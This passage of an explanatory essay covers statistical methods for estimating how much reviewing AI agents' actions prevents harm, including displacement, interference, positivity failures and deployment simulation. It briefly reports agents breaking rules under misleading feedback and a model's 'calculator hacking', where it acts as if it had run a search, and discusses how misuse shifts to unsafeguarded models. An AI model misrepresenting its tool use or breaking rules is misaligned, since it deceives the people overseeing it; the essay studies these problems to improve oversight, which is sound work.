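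This result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. The nine model-based estimates all come from the same runs, so their successes are not independent. The direct estimates are also noisy. If the comparison runs without review also numbered 456 and about half of all tasks succeeded, each direct estimate would have a margin of error of up to 6.5 percentage points. The test could detect a badly wrong model but might miss an error of a few percentage points, which could be enough to rank the rules in the wrong order.

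Randomising still saves runs. Testing nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, plus the runs without review, and a tenth rule would need hundreds more. The randomised runs can be reused to evaluate any rule based on the recorded history, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, has agents use a simulated phone and scores how closely they meet the requirements of each task. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call that involved time or calculations raised the final score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that group, which converts a date and time into a timestamp, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A developer who saw only the group average could miss the larger estimated effect for this tool. Both estimates are blips with random continuation, so they don't depend on the model.

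The timestamp result could still be luck. The study reports intervals for 49 overlapping groups in ToolSandbox but doesn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect in any group, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. A simple correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −2.6 to 16.4. That correction is probably too strict because the groups overlap, but the result is still better treated as tentative. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing promising tools in new randomised trials, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

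On a third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, they randomised misleading feedback instead of review. The same kind of feedback led to more rule-breaking at some stages of a task than at others.

It isn't clear how far the results for review extend to larger models. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to catch. The reviewer in these experiments was also stronger than the agents and could replace their calls, so some of the benefit may come from having a better model do part of the work. A reviewer that could only block calls might help less. Both review experiments measured how well the agents did the task. A safety team would want to repeat them measuring harm instead, which would take many more runs if harm is rare.

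Sawarni and colleagues also suggest publishing blips as "decision impact" scores, partly to help explain why particular tasks failed. I think the scores are more useful for deciding where to send reviewers. A blip is an average over many similar decisions, so, like an attributable fraction, it is weak evidence about what caused a single incident. In the two-action example, 4 of the 36 harmed tasks would have avoided harm only if both actions had been reviewed.

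### Patients who need treatment more than once

Researchers running some clinical trials also have to choose which effect to measure. People with sickle cell disease can have several pain crises, and in a *re-randomisation trial* they can enrol again for each new crisis and be randomly assigned a treatment each time. Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings*, distinguish a treatment's *policy benefit* from its *added benefit*. The policy benefit is the effect of giving the treatment in every episode compared with never giving it. The added benefit is the treatment's effect in the current episode beyond any benefit carried over from earlier episodes.

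Suppose each dose of a drug lowers a patient's pain score by 10 points in the current episode and by 4 points in the next. In the second episode, the drug's added benefit is 10 points, but its policy benefit is 14, because a patient who always gets the drug also benefits from the previous dose. With two episodes per patient, the policy benefit averages 12 points per episode.

The added benefit resembles a blip with random continuation, since both measure the effect of one treatment while the others are assigned at random. In the clinical trial, those other treatments come before the outcome of the current episode, but an agent's task has one outcome at the end, so checks after the current one also matter. Kahan and colleagues also assume that treatment doesn't change how many episodes a patient has. This assumption is reasonable for painkillers, which don't prevent crises, but poor for agents,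 because a review can easily change how many tool calls follow.

Estimating the added benefit also requires fewer assumptions than estimating the policy benefit. An analyst can estimate the added benefit by subtracting the average outcome of all control episodes from that of all treated episodes. *Independence estimators for re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* (Kahan, White and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which this estimate was unbiased in every scenario. Estimating the policy benefit requires a model of how treatment carries over between episodes. In the simulations, the policy benefit estimate was biased when the treatment influenced which kinds of patients enrolled again.

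The added benefit also has a drawback, because it averages over random sequences of treatment that no clinic would use. A blip has the same drawback when it comes from an experiment where a coin flip decides every later review. Kahan and colleagues suggest that researchers who mainly want the policy benefit, and doubt they can find a plausible model, could instead assign each patient the same treatment for every episode.

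The 456 direct runs per rule in the agent study are much like this. Direct tests are far easier to arrange with software than with patients, so a developer can use randomised checks to find a few promising rules and then test those directly before adopting one.

Another choice is whether to average over episodes or patients. If half the patients have one episode and half have two, an average over patients gives the two halves equal weight, while an average over episodes gives two-thirds of the weight to the patients with two. The group averages for agent review are taken over decisions, so they correspond to an average over episodes. With this kind of average, a tool may look worth reviewing mainly because of a few long tasks in which the agent calls it repeatedly.

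### When later actions are out of reach

Some actions in a task may be impossible to review, and this affects which of the three effects an analyst can estimate. Guo, Richardson and Robins (2021), in *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'*, give the example of hormone therapy after menopause and the risk of breast cancer. One study could compare women who take the therapy for a year and then stop with women who never take it. Another could compare continuous therapy with none. But a woman may develop a blood clot during the study, after which doctors may consider the therapy unsafe for her. If such women always stop, there are no data on what continuous therapy would do to them, so positivity fails. The first comparison avoids this problem because it requires no therapy after the first year.

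For an agent, the equivalent of the blood clot is a move into a closed network, like those in Group C. An analyst can't estimate the gain from reviewing every action. The analyst can still estimate the blip for an action before the move, assuming no later checks, and the gain from reviewing every action that reviewers can reach.

That gain may be smaller if review itself leads the agent to act where reviewers cannot reach. In the example with two independent actions, suppose that reviewing the first action leads the agent to carry out the second inside a closed network in half of all tasks. The blip of the first review with no later checks is still 16 harms per 100 tasks, because that figure already excludes any review of the second action. But a rule to review everything within reach would now leave 10 tasks in 100 harmed, so its gain would fall from 36 to 26.

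## When protecting some cases changes the risk in others

The calculations for the worked example assumed that reviewing one task doesn't affect any other. If it does, which is called interference, a task no longer has just two potential outcomes, because its outcome may also depend on which of the other 9,999 tasks are reviewed. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, point out that there is then no standard effect to estimate, whereas ordinary studies have the average treatment effect. "The effect of review" has no single value until someone states how many other tasks the developer reviews, and sometimes which ones.

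### Displacement, deterrence and sharing

Protecting some cases can push harm into others, which is called *displacement*. For example, a user whose request is refused by one service may take it to another without the safeguard. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) mentions a similar problem in urban policy, where a renewal programme in one town may draw investment away from others, leaving the overall effect unclear. AI models without the safeguard are not hard to find. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced models with open weights tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months.

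Partial coverage can also protect uncovered cases through *deterrence*. If users know that a developer reviews some tasks but can't tell which, some may give up on misuse altogether. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open weights mathematically and includes a related effect, in which safeguards that skilled users can remove still deter some opportunistic misuse.

Agents that work together can affect one another by sharing files, credentials or conclusions, so stopping one agent's mistake may protect its partners. Tasks can also affect one another by sharing reviewers. *Causal Inference When Counterfactuals Depend on the Proportion of All Subjects Exposed* (Miles, Petersen and van der Laan, 2017) studied Kenyan HIV clinics that moved some care of stable patients from clinical officers to nurses and other staff. Each patient's benefit probably depended on how many others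 had enrolled, because they all needed the same nurses' time.

### Direct, spillover and overall effects

Suppose agents work in pairs, and an agent's risk of causing harm depends on whether reviewers check its partner as well.

| | Partner not reviewed | Partner reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not reviewed | 10% | 6% |
| Agent reviewed | 2% | 1% |

Let α be the coverage, with the reviewed agents chosen at random. E[Y(0; α)] is the average harm for an unreviewed agent at that coverage, E[Y(1; α)] is the average for a reviewed agent, and E[Y(α)] is the average for all agents. Jia and colleagues set out three effects that the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined for vaccines:

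- The *direct effect* at coverage α is E[Y(0; α)] − E[Y(1; α)].
- The *spillover effect* on unreviewed cases, when coverage changes from α to α′, is E[Y(0; α)] − E[Y(0; α′)].
- The *overall effect* of the same change is E[Y(α)] − E[Y(α′)].

When almost no agents are reviewed, the direct effect is 8 percentage points (10% minus 2%). At 50% coverage, half of all partners are reviewed, so the average risk is 8% for unreviewed agents and 1.5% for reviewed ones, and the direct effect is 6.5 points. Near full coverage, it is 5 points. Karwa and colleagues show that the direct effect would stay constant if the effects were additive, meaning that a partner's review lowered an agent's risk by the same number of points whether or not the agent was also reviewed.

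Raising coverage from zero to 50% lowers the average risk from 10% to 4.75%, an overall effect of 5.25 points. The direct effect on the reviewed half accounts for 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 points, and the spillover effect accounts for the other 2. A developer that estimated the benefit by multiplying the direct effect by coverage would miss more than a third of it.

### Displacement in the worked example

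Reviewing every task within reach would remove 80 harms from Group B and 20 from Group A, leaving 270. If a quarter of the 80 harms removed from Group B reappeared in Group C, Group C would have 220 harms instead of 200. The total would then be 290, so the expansion would prevent 80 harms rather than 100. The spillover effect in Group C would be −1 percentage point, because the risk there would rise from 10% to 11%.

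| Effect of the expansion on Group C | Harms in C | All harms | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 270 | 100 |
| A quarter of the harms removed from B reappear | 220 | 290 | 80 |
| All the harms removed from B reappear | 280 | 350 | 20 |
| Deterrence removes a tenth of C's harms | 180 | 250 | 120 |

Displacement changes the other estimands as well. If the present reviews displace harm at the same rate, 20 of the 200 harms now in Group C were displaced from Group B. In that case, there would be 440 harms without any review, not the 460 estimated by ignoring displacement, and the current reviewers prevent 70 harms rather than 90.

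The incremental effect loses its main advantage because, although it doesn't depend on the harm rate for reviewed tasks in Group C, it assumes that the rate for unreviewed tasks there stays the same. If a quarter of Group B's reduction moved to Group C, doubling the odds would prevent 25 harms instead of 32.

The attributable effect is harder to correct. If the developer could review every task, people attempting misuse could not move to an unreviewed task within the deployment. The developer can't tell from its records whether they would give up or go to another company.

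In that last case, the developer's own records would show a reduction in harm even if the same harm occurred elsewhere. A similar issue arises in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which compares the risk with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. How much risk the assistant adds depends on whether people in the "no assistant" scenario can use another model.

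The direct benefit of a measure can be larger than its total benefit. Studies of COVID-19 vaccines often treat the direct benefit as a minimum, because vaccination also protects other people. Jia and colleagues found that this assumption held in a simulated epidemic as long as the vaccine, the virus and people's behaviour stayed constant, but failed when contacts between people quadrupled from day 300. Vaccination had helped some people avoid early infections that would have made them immune, and they were then exposed to the virus when it was spreading faster.

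Displaced harm can also be worse than the harm it replaces. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that low vaccination coverage against rubella in children increased infections among people aged 15 and over, and with them the number of babies born with congenital rubella. Similarly, the 20 harms that move to Group C could be more serious than the 80 that disappear from Group B, and the total of 290 would then make the measure look better than it is.

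A brief search found no measurement of how much harm AI safeguards displace or deter, so the quarter in the example is only an illustration. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats how quickly adversaries find a substitute as an input that researchers still have to measure. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, estimated effects that spread between people and AI accounts, but on a simulated platform where language models played both. Their results are evidence that their method works, but don't show how large spillovers are on a real platform.

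### Randomising groups instead of requests

A developer might try to measure the benefit of review by randomly reviewing half of the 2,000 tasks in Group B. If review shifts harm to Group C, the test correctly measures the effect on Group B but misses the increase in harm in Group C.

If the displaced harm goes to the unreviewed half of Group B instead, the test gives the wrong answer even there. Suppose a quarter of the 80 prevented harms reappear in that half. The reviewed tasks then include 20 harms and the unreviewed tasks include 120, so review seems to prevent 100. But the total has fallen by only 60, from 200 to 140. The test overstates the benefit of review because the displaced harms raise the count in the comparison group.

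Deterrence has the opposite effect. If users can't tell which tasks will get a review, the risk drops in both halves, so the difference between them leaves out much of the benefit.

*Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes one solution, which is to randomise whole groups first and then the individuals within them. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that first assigned each village a "dosage" and then chose which households received the programme. This let the researchers look for effects on untreated households in treated villages. Economists use similar experiments to measure displacement, according to *Interference and Spillover Effects*, an online textbook chapter.

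A developer could randomly assign customers or regions to different levels of review coverage and count all the harm at each level, including harm in tasks that reviewers can't see. Comparing the totals gives the overall effect, and comparing the harm in unreviewed tasks across levels gives the spillover effect.

Suppose the developer divides the 10,000 tasks among 20 regions with the same mix of tasks. Ten regions keep their present coverage and average 18.5 harms each, and the other ten review everything within reach and average 14.5. Multiplying the difference of 4 by 20 regions gives the correct total of 80. If the developer had instead tested single requests in Groups A and B, it would have predicted a difference of 5.

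Detecting the displacement itself would be much harder. It adds one harm per region in Group C, raising the number from 10 to 11, but the margin of error on that comparison would be about 2.7 harms even if the regions were otherwise identical. Reducing the margin to one harm would take roughly 70 regions of this size in each arm, or 70,000 tasks in total. A developer that found no significant displacement in the smaller experiment would have learned very little about whether any occurred.

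The groups also have to be separate. If users respond to review in one region by moving to another, the regions interfere with each other, just as single requests did. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that the two-stage design may not be feasible when groups of people who affect one another overlap. The same problem would arise with agents that belong to several teams.

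Another option is to randomise by time period, for example by randomly choosing a coverage level for each week. This can work when everyone uses the same service, but the effects of one week may carry over into the next. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) describes a hypothetical four-day experiment in which a coin flip decides each day whether a campus radio station urges students to register to vote. If the announcement also affects registrations the next day, students can be exposed on a day without an announcement. The chance of exposure is therefore one-half on the first day and three-quarters on each later day. Similarly, people who move their misuse to another service during a week of heavy review may stay away the following week, so the developer would need longer periods or gaps between them.

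A developer that raises coverage everywhere in stages can also compare total harm before and after each stage. This is easier to arrange, but anything else that changed at the same time, such as the model, could have caused the difference.

Unless coverage has varied, the developer needs further assumptions to estimate the overall effect of changing it. Miles and colleagues show that data from a single interacting group can support estimates only for interventions that leave the share of treated people unchanged. For example, the developer might be able to use records from a deployment with 30% coverage to estimate the effect of moving its 3,000 reviews to different tasks, but not the effect of doing 8,000 reviews.

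Even the first estimate requires outcomes to depend only on how many other tasks are reviewed, not on which ones. Displacement in the worked example violates this assumption. Moving 1,000 reviews from Group A to Group B leaves coverage at 30% but shifts 20 harms into Group C, so the move prevents 55 harms instead of 75.

### Choosing an effect that can guide policy

Researchers often respond to interference by estimating the average outcome at each level of exposure, such as the average harm for agents with no reviewed partners and for agents with at least one. *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (Loomba and Eckles, 2026) argues that these averages are often not enough to choose a policy, even when researchers describe the exposures correctly. A developer chooses which agents to review, and the same policy can expose different agents to different degrees.

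A small network illustrates their argument. Suppose two coordinator agents each work with the same three worker agents, so coordinators have three partners and workers have two. Suppose also that reviewing an agent doesn't change its own risk, and that any agent without a reviewed partner has a 20% risk. In one version, having at least one reviewed partner lowers a coordinator's risk to 5% and does nothing for workers. In the other, it lowers a worker's risk to 10% and does nothing for coordinators. When every agent has a reviewed partner, the average risk across the five is 14% in both versions, so a researcher who reported only the averages by exposure would get identical results.

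Suppose the developer now reviews each agent with probability one-half. A coordinator then has at least one reviewed partner seven-eighths of the time, and a worker three-quarters of the time. Average risk falls by 5.25 points if coordinators benefit, but by only 4.5 points if workers do. If reviewing half the agents is worthwhile only when it lowers average risk by more than 5 points, the developer should adopt the policy only if coordinators benefit, and can't tell from the averages by exposure whether they do.

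Loomba and Eckles also reanalysed a field experiment on whether people took up insurance. The averages by number of treated neighbours were compatible with a wide range of average outcomes for most policies. Only one average outcome was possible under the policy of treating nobody, because everyone then has the same exposure.

Loomba and Eckles recommend comparing the estimated average outcome across all cases under each policy. In the notation for population intervention effects, this is E[Y] − E[Y(d)], as long as d specifies the treatment of every case at once and Y(d) includes any spillover. For the expansion of review, the difference is 370 − 290 = 80. This comparison is enough to choose a policy if the developer wants the lowest average harm, allowing for the cost of the reviews. It is also an average of effects on single cases, since each case has an expected outcome under both policies.

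Comparing the review policies that a developer is considering can require a smaller sample than comparing always reviewing with never reviewing. If each agent works with ten others and coin flips decide the reviews, only one agent in 2,048 will have a review for itself and all its partners. Karwa and colleagues show that, without a model of the outcomes, the sample needed to compare fixed exposures like this one can grow exponentially with the number of partners. When the experiment matches the policies that the developer wants to compare, every agent's outcome is useful, and the required sample grows much more slowly.

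But many people want to know a different effect on single cases from the one this comparison averages. A customer deciding whether to have her own task reviewed needs the direct effect at present coverage. Scientists may want to know what happens to an agent when one partner gets a review, even if no policy could arrange this for every agent. Loomba and Eckles accept that other estimands are still useful for basic research on behaviour.

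The policy comparison also doesn't show why review had the effect it did. A net reduction of 80 harms might mean that review is fairly weak, or that it prevents 100 harms and displaces 20. If review is weak, the developer should probably improve its reviewers. If review is displacing harm, better reviewers in Group B might displace even more, and the developer may do more good by finding a safeguard that works in Group C.

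## Estimating the effect from tests and deployment records

The worked example gives the harm rates for every group, but a real developer has to estimate them. It can do this in five steps: listing the cases and marking which ones the measure can reach, recording why each case did or didn't get the measure, choosing between a randomised test and existing records, estimating the effect, and checking the result for common errors.

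### Setting up the records

The list needs one row for every task, including tasks that no reviewer could see. A developer that took its list from the reviewing software would leave out Group C and count 170 harms at present instead of 370.

Each task's row in the data should record what the developer knew before anyone decided whether to review the task, such as its type, the customer and the model version. It should also record whether a reviewer could have checked the task, whether one did, whether harm followed and how the developer found out. Analysts shouldn't adjust for anything that happened after the review, such as the number of later errors, because the review may have changed it.

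What the analyst has to adjust for depends on why each task was reviewed. If the task was drawn at random, the analyst only needs to adjust for its probability of being drawn. If an automatic risk flag selected it, the analyst can compare it with unreviewed tasks that had the same flag, if there are any. If a reviewer chose it on a hunch and didn't write the hunch down, later analysis can't recover the reason for the choice.

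### A randomised test or existing records

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifiability from estimation. An effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it, given the stated assumptions. Estimation is the problem of getting close to the effect with limited data.

Most logs come from whatever policy the developer was following at the time, so reviewed and unreviewed tasks differ in ways that also affect harm. The developer can avoid this by choosing at random which tasks to review, since reviewers who can't check everything have to leave some out anyway. The probabilities don't have to be equal. The developer could review 90% of the tasks that look dangerous and 10% of the rest, as long as it knows each task's probability of review and keeps it above zero and below one. When one task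 contains many checks, the developer has to randomise single tool calls instead, and when reviewing one task affects others, it has to randomise whole groups of tasks.

Existing records cost less and are available immediately, but the analyst has to assume exchangeability within each group. Neither approach can show what effect review would have in Group C, because reviewers can't enter a closed network even if a lottery assigns them to it.

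### Standardising, reweighting and combining the two

In the example's records, the harm rate is 4.9% for unreviewed tasks and 1.0% for reviewed tasks. This crude gap of 3.9 percentage points is larger than the true average exposure effect of 3.5 points.

This is fairly close, but only because two errors partly cancel. Among the 8,000 tasks within reach, the crude gap is 1.8 points, smaller than the true effect of 2.4, because reviewers check half of the risky tasks and only a third of the routine ones. Group C adds 2,000 risky tasks to the unreviewed side and none to the reviewed side, which raises the gap to 3.9.

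The *g-formula* removes the first error by standardising. The analyst takes the harm rate among reviewed tasks in each group and averages these rates using each group's share of all tasks, not its share of reviewed tasks:

E[Y(1)] = Σ P(group) × P(harm | group, reviewed).

For Groups A and B, this gives 6,000 × 0.5% + 2,000 × 2% = 70 harms if reviewers checked every task. The same calculation with the rates for unreviewed tasks gives 60 + 200 = 260 harms if they checked none, a difference of 190.

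*Inverse probability weighting* gives the same answer. Reviewers check one in three tasks in Group A, so each reviewed task there counts as three. They check one in two in Group B, so each reviewed task there counts as two.

| Group | Chance of review | Weight of each reviewed task | Harms in reviewed tasks | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 1/2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
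| C | 0 | 1/0, undefined | no reviewed tasks | unknown |

The weighted total for Groups A and B is again 70. The two methods agree exactly here because the example has only three groups. Real tasks come with long instructions, conversation histories and customer details, so hardly any two are alike, and the analyst needs a statistical model. The analyst models how likely harm is for the g-formula and how likely review is for weighting, and either model can be wrong.

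A *doubly robust* estimator uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. The analyst first predicts the outcome of every task. For each task that reviewers saw, the analyst then subtracts the predicted outcome from the actual one and divides the difference by the task's chance of review. Adding these results to the predicted total gives the estimate.

Suppose the model predicts harm in 1% of reviewed Group B tasks instead of 2%. The predicted total is 30 + 20 = 50. The 1,000 reviewed tasks in Group B contain 20 harms, 10 more than the model predicted. Each reviewed task stands for two tasks, so the correction adds 10 × 2 = 20 and the total is 70. Now suppose the predictions are right but the analyst believes that reviewers check only one in four Group B tasks. The prediction errors then average zero, so multiplying them by the wrong weight leaves the total at 70. If both the predictions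 and the assumed review rate are wrong, the total is 50 + 10 × 4 = 90, and the method does not correct the error.

For logs with many features, Frauen and colleagues recommend a related approach called double machine learning. The analyst uses flexible models to predict both review and harm from those features, then estimates the effect of review from the variation that the models leave unexplained. Modelling errors bias this estimate less, but the analyst still has to assume that the log contains everything that influenced both review and harm.

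### What failed positivity costs

None of these methods works for Group C, because none of its tasks were reviewed. The g-formula needs a harm rate among reviewed tasks, and weighting would require dividing by zero. From the records alone, review could leave anywhere from none to all 2,000 of the Group C tasks harmed. Reviewing every task would then leave between 70 and 2,070 harmed tasks in total, compared with 460 if no tasks were reviewed. The average exposure effect therefore lies between −1,610 and 390 harms prevented per 10,000 tasks.

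This range is 20 percentage points wide because Group C makes up 20% of the tasks. Ten more years of similar records wouldn't narrow it, but assumptions can. If review never causes harm, Group C would have at most its present 200 harms with review, and the effect is between 190 and 390. If review could at worst double the harm there, the range is −10 to 390. A developer reporting such bounds should state which assumption it made, since review can sometimes cause harm.

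The effect of covering everything within reach is still identified, at 100 harms or 1.0 percentage point. Group C stays unreviewed either way, so its unknown rate cancels out when comparing outcomes with and without the expansion.

To find the margin of error, let m be the number of unreviewed tasks in a group, n₀ and n₁ the numbers of unreviewed and reviewed tasks, and p₀ and p₁ their harm rates. The group's estimate is m(p₀ − p₁), with variance

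m²[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁].

The variance is about 79 for Group A and 110 for Group B, so the standard error of the total is √189, or about 14 harms. If we treat the group sizes as fixed, the 95% interval runs from about 73 to 127 harms, or 0.7 to 1.3 points.

Extrapolating with a statistical model can hide the problem in Group C. If an analyst merged Groups B and C, the software would report an average exposure effect of 350, with a 95% interval of about 290 to 410. The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of harms but not for the possibility that review works differently in closed networks. Bonvini and colleagues describe this kind of regression as trading high variance for high bias.

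*Estimation of the Average Causal Effect in Longitudinal Data With Time-Varying Exposures* (Rudolph, Benkeser and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of model can matter, using a trial of low-dose aspirin in 1,228 women at high risk of losing a pregnancy. Rudolph and colleagues wanted to know how many more women would have become pregnant within 26 weeks if they had all kept taking aspirin than if they had all kept taking a placebo. But many women stopped taking their pills, and by week 26 the average estimated chance of having complied throughout was 0.4%.

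| Analysis | Extra pregnancies per 100 women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible doubly robust estimator | 1.27 | −9.83 to 12.38 |
| Weighting with more smoothing | 5.77 | −1.13 to 13.05 |
| Original analysis, g-formula with simpler models | 8 | 4.64 to 10.96 |

Only the original analysis clearly favours aspirin. The simpler models gained precision by sharing information between weeks and between women who did and didn't comply. If that sharing was unjustified, the results would be what Rudolph and colleagues call "precisely incorrect". They advise using a flexible method and accepting the uncertainty, smoothing over the gaps and defending the assumptions, or estimating a different effect. For the developer, an obvious alternative is the effect of applying the safety measure to every case where it can be applied.

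### When reviewers choose the riskiest tasks

Frauen and colleagues give the example of a system that sends harder questions to a larger language model. In the logs, the larger model may appear worse than the smaller one because it was given harder questions. Logs can mislead about the effect of review in the same way when people or software choose to review the cases that seem most dangerous.

Suppose half of the 2,000 tasks in Group B look alarming and would end in harm 19% of the time without review, while the other half would do so 1% of the time. The average is still 10%, and review still cuts harm by four-fifths in both halves. If reviewers check exactly the 1,000 alarming tasks, harm occurs in 3.8% of reviewed tasks and 1% of unreviewed ones. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that review increases harm, when it actually prevents 152 harms.

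Recording what alarmed the reviewers would expose the confounding but wouldn't be enough to estimate the effect. Every alarming task got a review and no other task did, so positivity fails in both halves. The developer has to assign reviews partly at random. If reviewers check a random 90% of the alarming tasks and 10% of the others, the reviewed tasks contain on average 34.2 harms from alarming tasks and 0.2 from the rest. Weighting gives 34.2/0.9 + 0.2/0.1 = 40 harms with full review. The same calculation for unreviewed tasks gives 19/0.1 + 9/0.9 = 200 harms with no review. Both totals are correct, even though most reviews still go to the alarming tasks.

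This bias is most visible when a measure seems to cause harm, but milder bias makes the measure look weak. To check for it, analysts can compare reviewed and unreviewed tasks within each group on something that happened before the review, such as failed commands. If they differ, reviewers probably responded to something that the groups don't capture. An estimate that changes a lot whenever the analyst adds another feature is also a bad sign.

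Analysts can also calculate how strong the hidden differences would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, the 5,000 unreviewed tasks within reach now produce 140 harms, and the estimate of 100 prevented harms assumes that 40 would remain after review. For the benefit to disappear, all 140 would have to remain, so these tasks would need to be 3.5 times as prone to harm under review as the reviewed tasks in the same groups. That seems unlikely if reviewers tended to pick the more dangerous tasks, since the ones they left should be safer.

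### Extreme weights and rare harms

Suppose reviewers had checked only 20 of the 2,000 tasks in Group B. Positivity would still hold, but each reviewed task would represent 100 tasks. The correct number of harms under full review is 40, but the weighted estimate could only be a multiple of 100. About two-thirds of the time it would be 0, wrongly suggesting that review prevents all harms.

A better estimator cannot fully avoid this problem. Bonvini and colleagues cite a lower limit on the variance of any well-behaved estimator of the average exposure effect, and that limit contains the reciprocal of the chance of treatment. They think the high variance accurately reflects how little the data can show about a scenario in which everyone gets a treatment that almost nobody gets now. Analysts can spot the problem by listing the largest weights and checking how much the estimate changes when they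 remove a few tasks.

Machine learning still requires judgement. Zivich and colleagues describe using a random forest, an algorithm that sorts people into many small groups, to estimate the chance of treatment in their made-up sample of 246 people. With at least ten people per group, the estimates were close to those of a simple model. With a minimum of five on the same data, the algorithm could estimate a chance of zero, and calculating the weights then meant dividing by zero.

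Rare harms cause similar trouble even when coverage is high. If every harm rate in the example were a hundredth as large, the 3,000 reviewed tasks would contain no harm 74% of the time. A developer could not conclude from this that review had eliminated harm, because with no harms in 1,000 reviewed Group B tasks, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.3%, three times the 0.1% rate without review. Matching the relative precision of the original example would take about a million tasks.

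If checking outcomes takes the most work, the developer can check a larger share of the cases where harm is likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of stratified sampling for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would usually miss.

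The correction uses inverse weights, so it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a million logs contain 100 harms, and a detector flags 10,000 logs that include 90 of them. The developer examines 5,000 flagged logs, each counted as two, and 5,000 unflagged logs, each counted as 198. It finds about 45 harms among the flagged logs and, 95% of the time, none among the unflagged logs, so its estimate is usually about 90. If it finds one unflagged harm, the estimate rises to about 288.

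### Harm that only the measure detects

The records in the example so far include every harm, but real records may not. A developer may learn about harm in a reviewed task from the reviewer, but about harm in an unreviewed task only if the customer complains. Group B has 20 harms among its 1,000 reviewed tasks and 100 among its 1,000 unreviewed tasks. If reviewers record all 20 but customers report only 15 of the 100, review seems to increase harm by a third.

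The bias can also make reviewed tasks look safer than they are. This happens if the developer relies on reviewers' reports and assumes that a reviewed task without a report went well, because a reviewer who misses a dangerous action won't report it. One sign of bias is a jump in recorded harm when coverage rises, especially if customer complaints stay the same. Another is that the developer learns about harms in reviewed and unreviewed tasks through different channels, so the log should include how the developer found out about each harm.

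The remedy is to measure harm the same way whether or not a reviewer saw the task. An auditor could examine a random sample of reviewed and unreviewed tasks without knowing which were which. This can be expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. Frauen and colleagues warn that if the judge is biased, for example towards long answers, judging more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

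They suggest combining many automated judgements with a small sample checked by humans. Suppose an automated judge finds harm in 6% of all unreviewed Group B tasks. Human auditors check a random subset of these tasks and find harm in 10%, while the judge finds it in 6% of the same subset. Adding the average difference of 4 points to the judge's overall figure gives an estimate of 10%. This is the same correction as in the doubly robust estimator, with the judge supplying the predictions. The developer should apply it separately to reviewed and unreviewed tasks, because the judge may make different mistakes in each.

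### Moving from test cases to real ones

On-and-off tests avoid confounding, but testers still have to generalize the result to the deployment. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) sets out what this requires, using a trial of two operations for obesity as its running example. The trial must record the features that affect the outcome and differ between participants and other patients. Every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of taking part. The treatment must also be the same outside the trial, which may not be true of surgery if only hospitals with very experienced teams take part.

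A developer that tests review with its best reviewers and plenty of time learns little about how well tired reviewers with a long queue would perform. If no test task resembles the work inside customers' closed networks, the developer can't estimate review's effect there by reweighting its test results.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, using a set of user queries that includes some outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of the total, the precision of the system's answers fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.935, though the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. But when the right answers changed for queries that looked the same as before, the features contained no information that could be used to correct the results. New labels helped when the change was small, but when it was larger,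 the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. In agent review, reweighting can correct for a rise in the share of risky tasks, but a new model that fails differently on the same tasks requires new outcome data.

Williams and colleagues built a more realistic test from real conversations. They took the opening of each conversation from an earlier ChatGPT deployment, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the model's release, they repeated the count on its conversations with real users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

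Across 60 pairs of deployments and types of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, counting only the types of banned content that both covered. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

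The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations in the simulator. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from real traffic had to come from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The artificial environment therefore contributed more to the worst errors than the mix of conversations, which reweighting can correct.

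The study predicts rates of misbehaviour and doesn't estimate the effect of a safeguard. A developer could estimate that effect by running the simulation with and without the safeguard. If the simulator made harm 21 times too rare in both runs, the difference between them would also be 21 times too small, although the percentage reduction would be right. The error may differ between the runs, however. The data also left out business customers and users of the API and Codex, so an estimate for them would be an extrapolation.

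### Models that behave differently when tested

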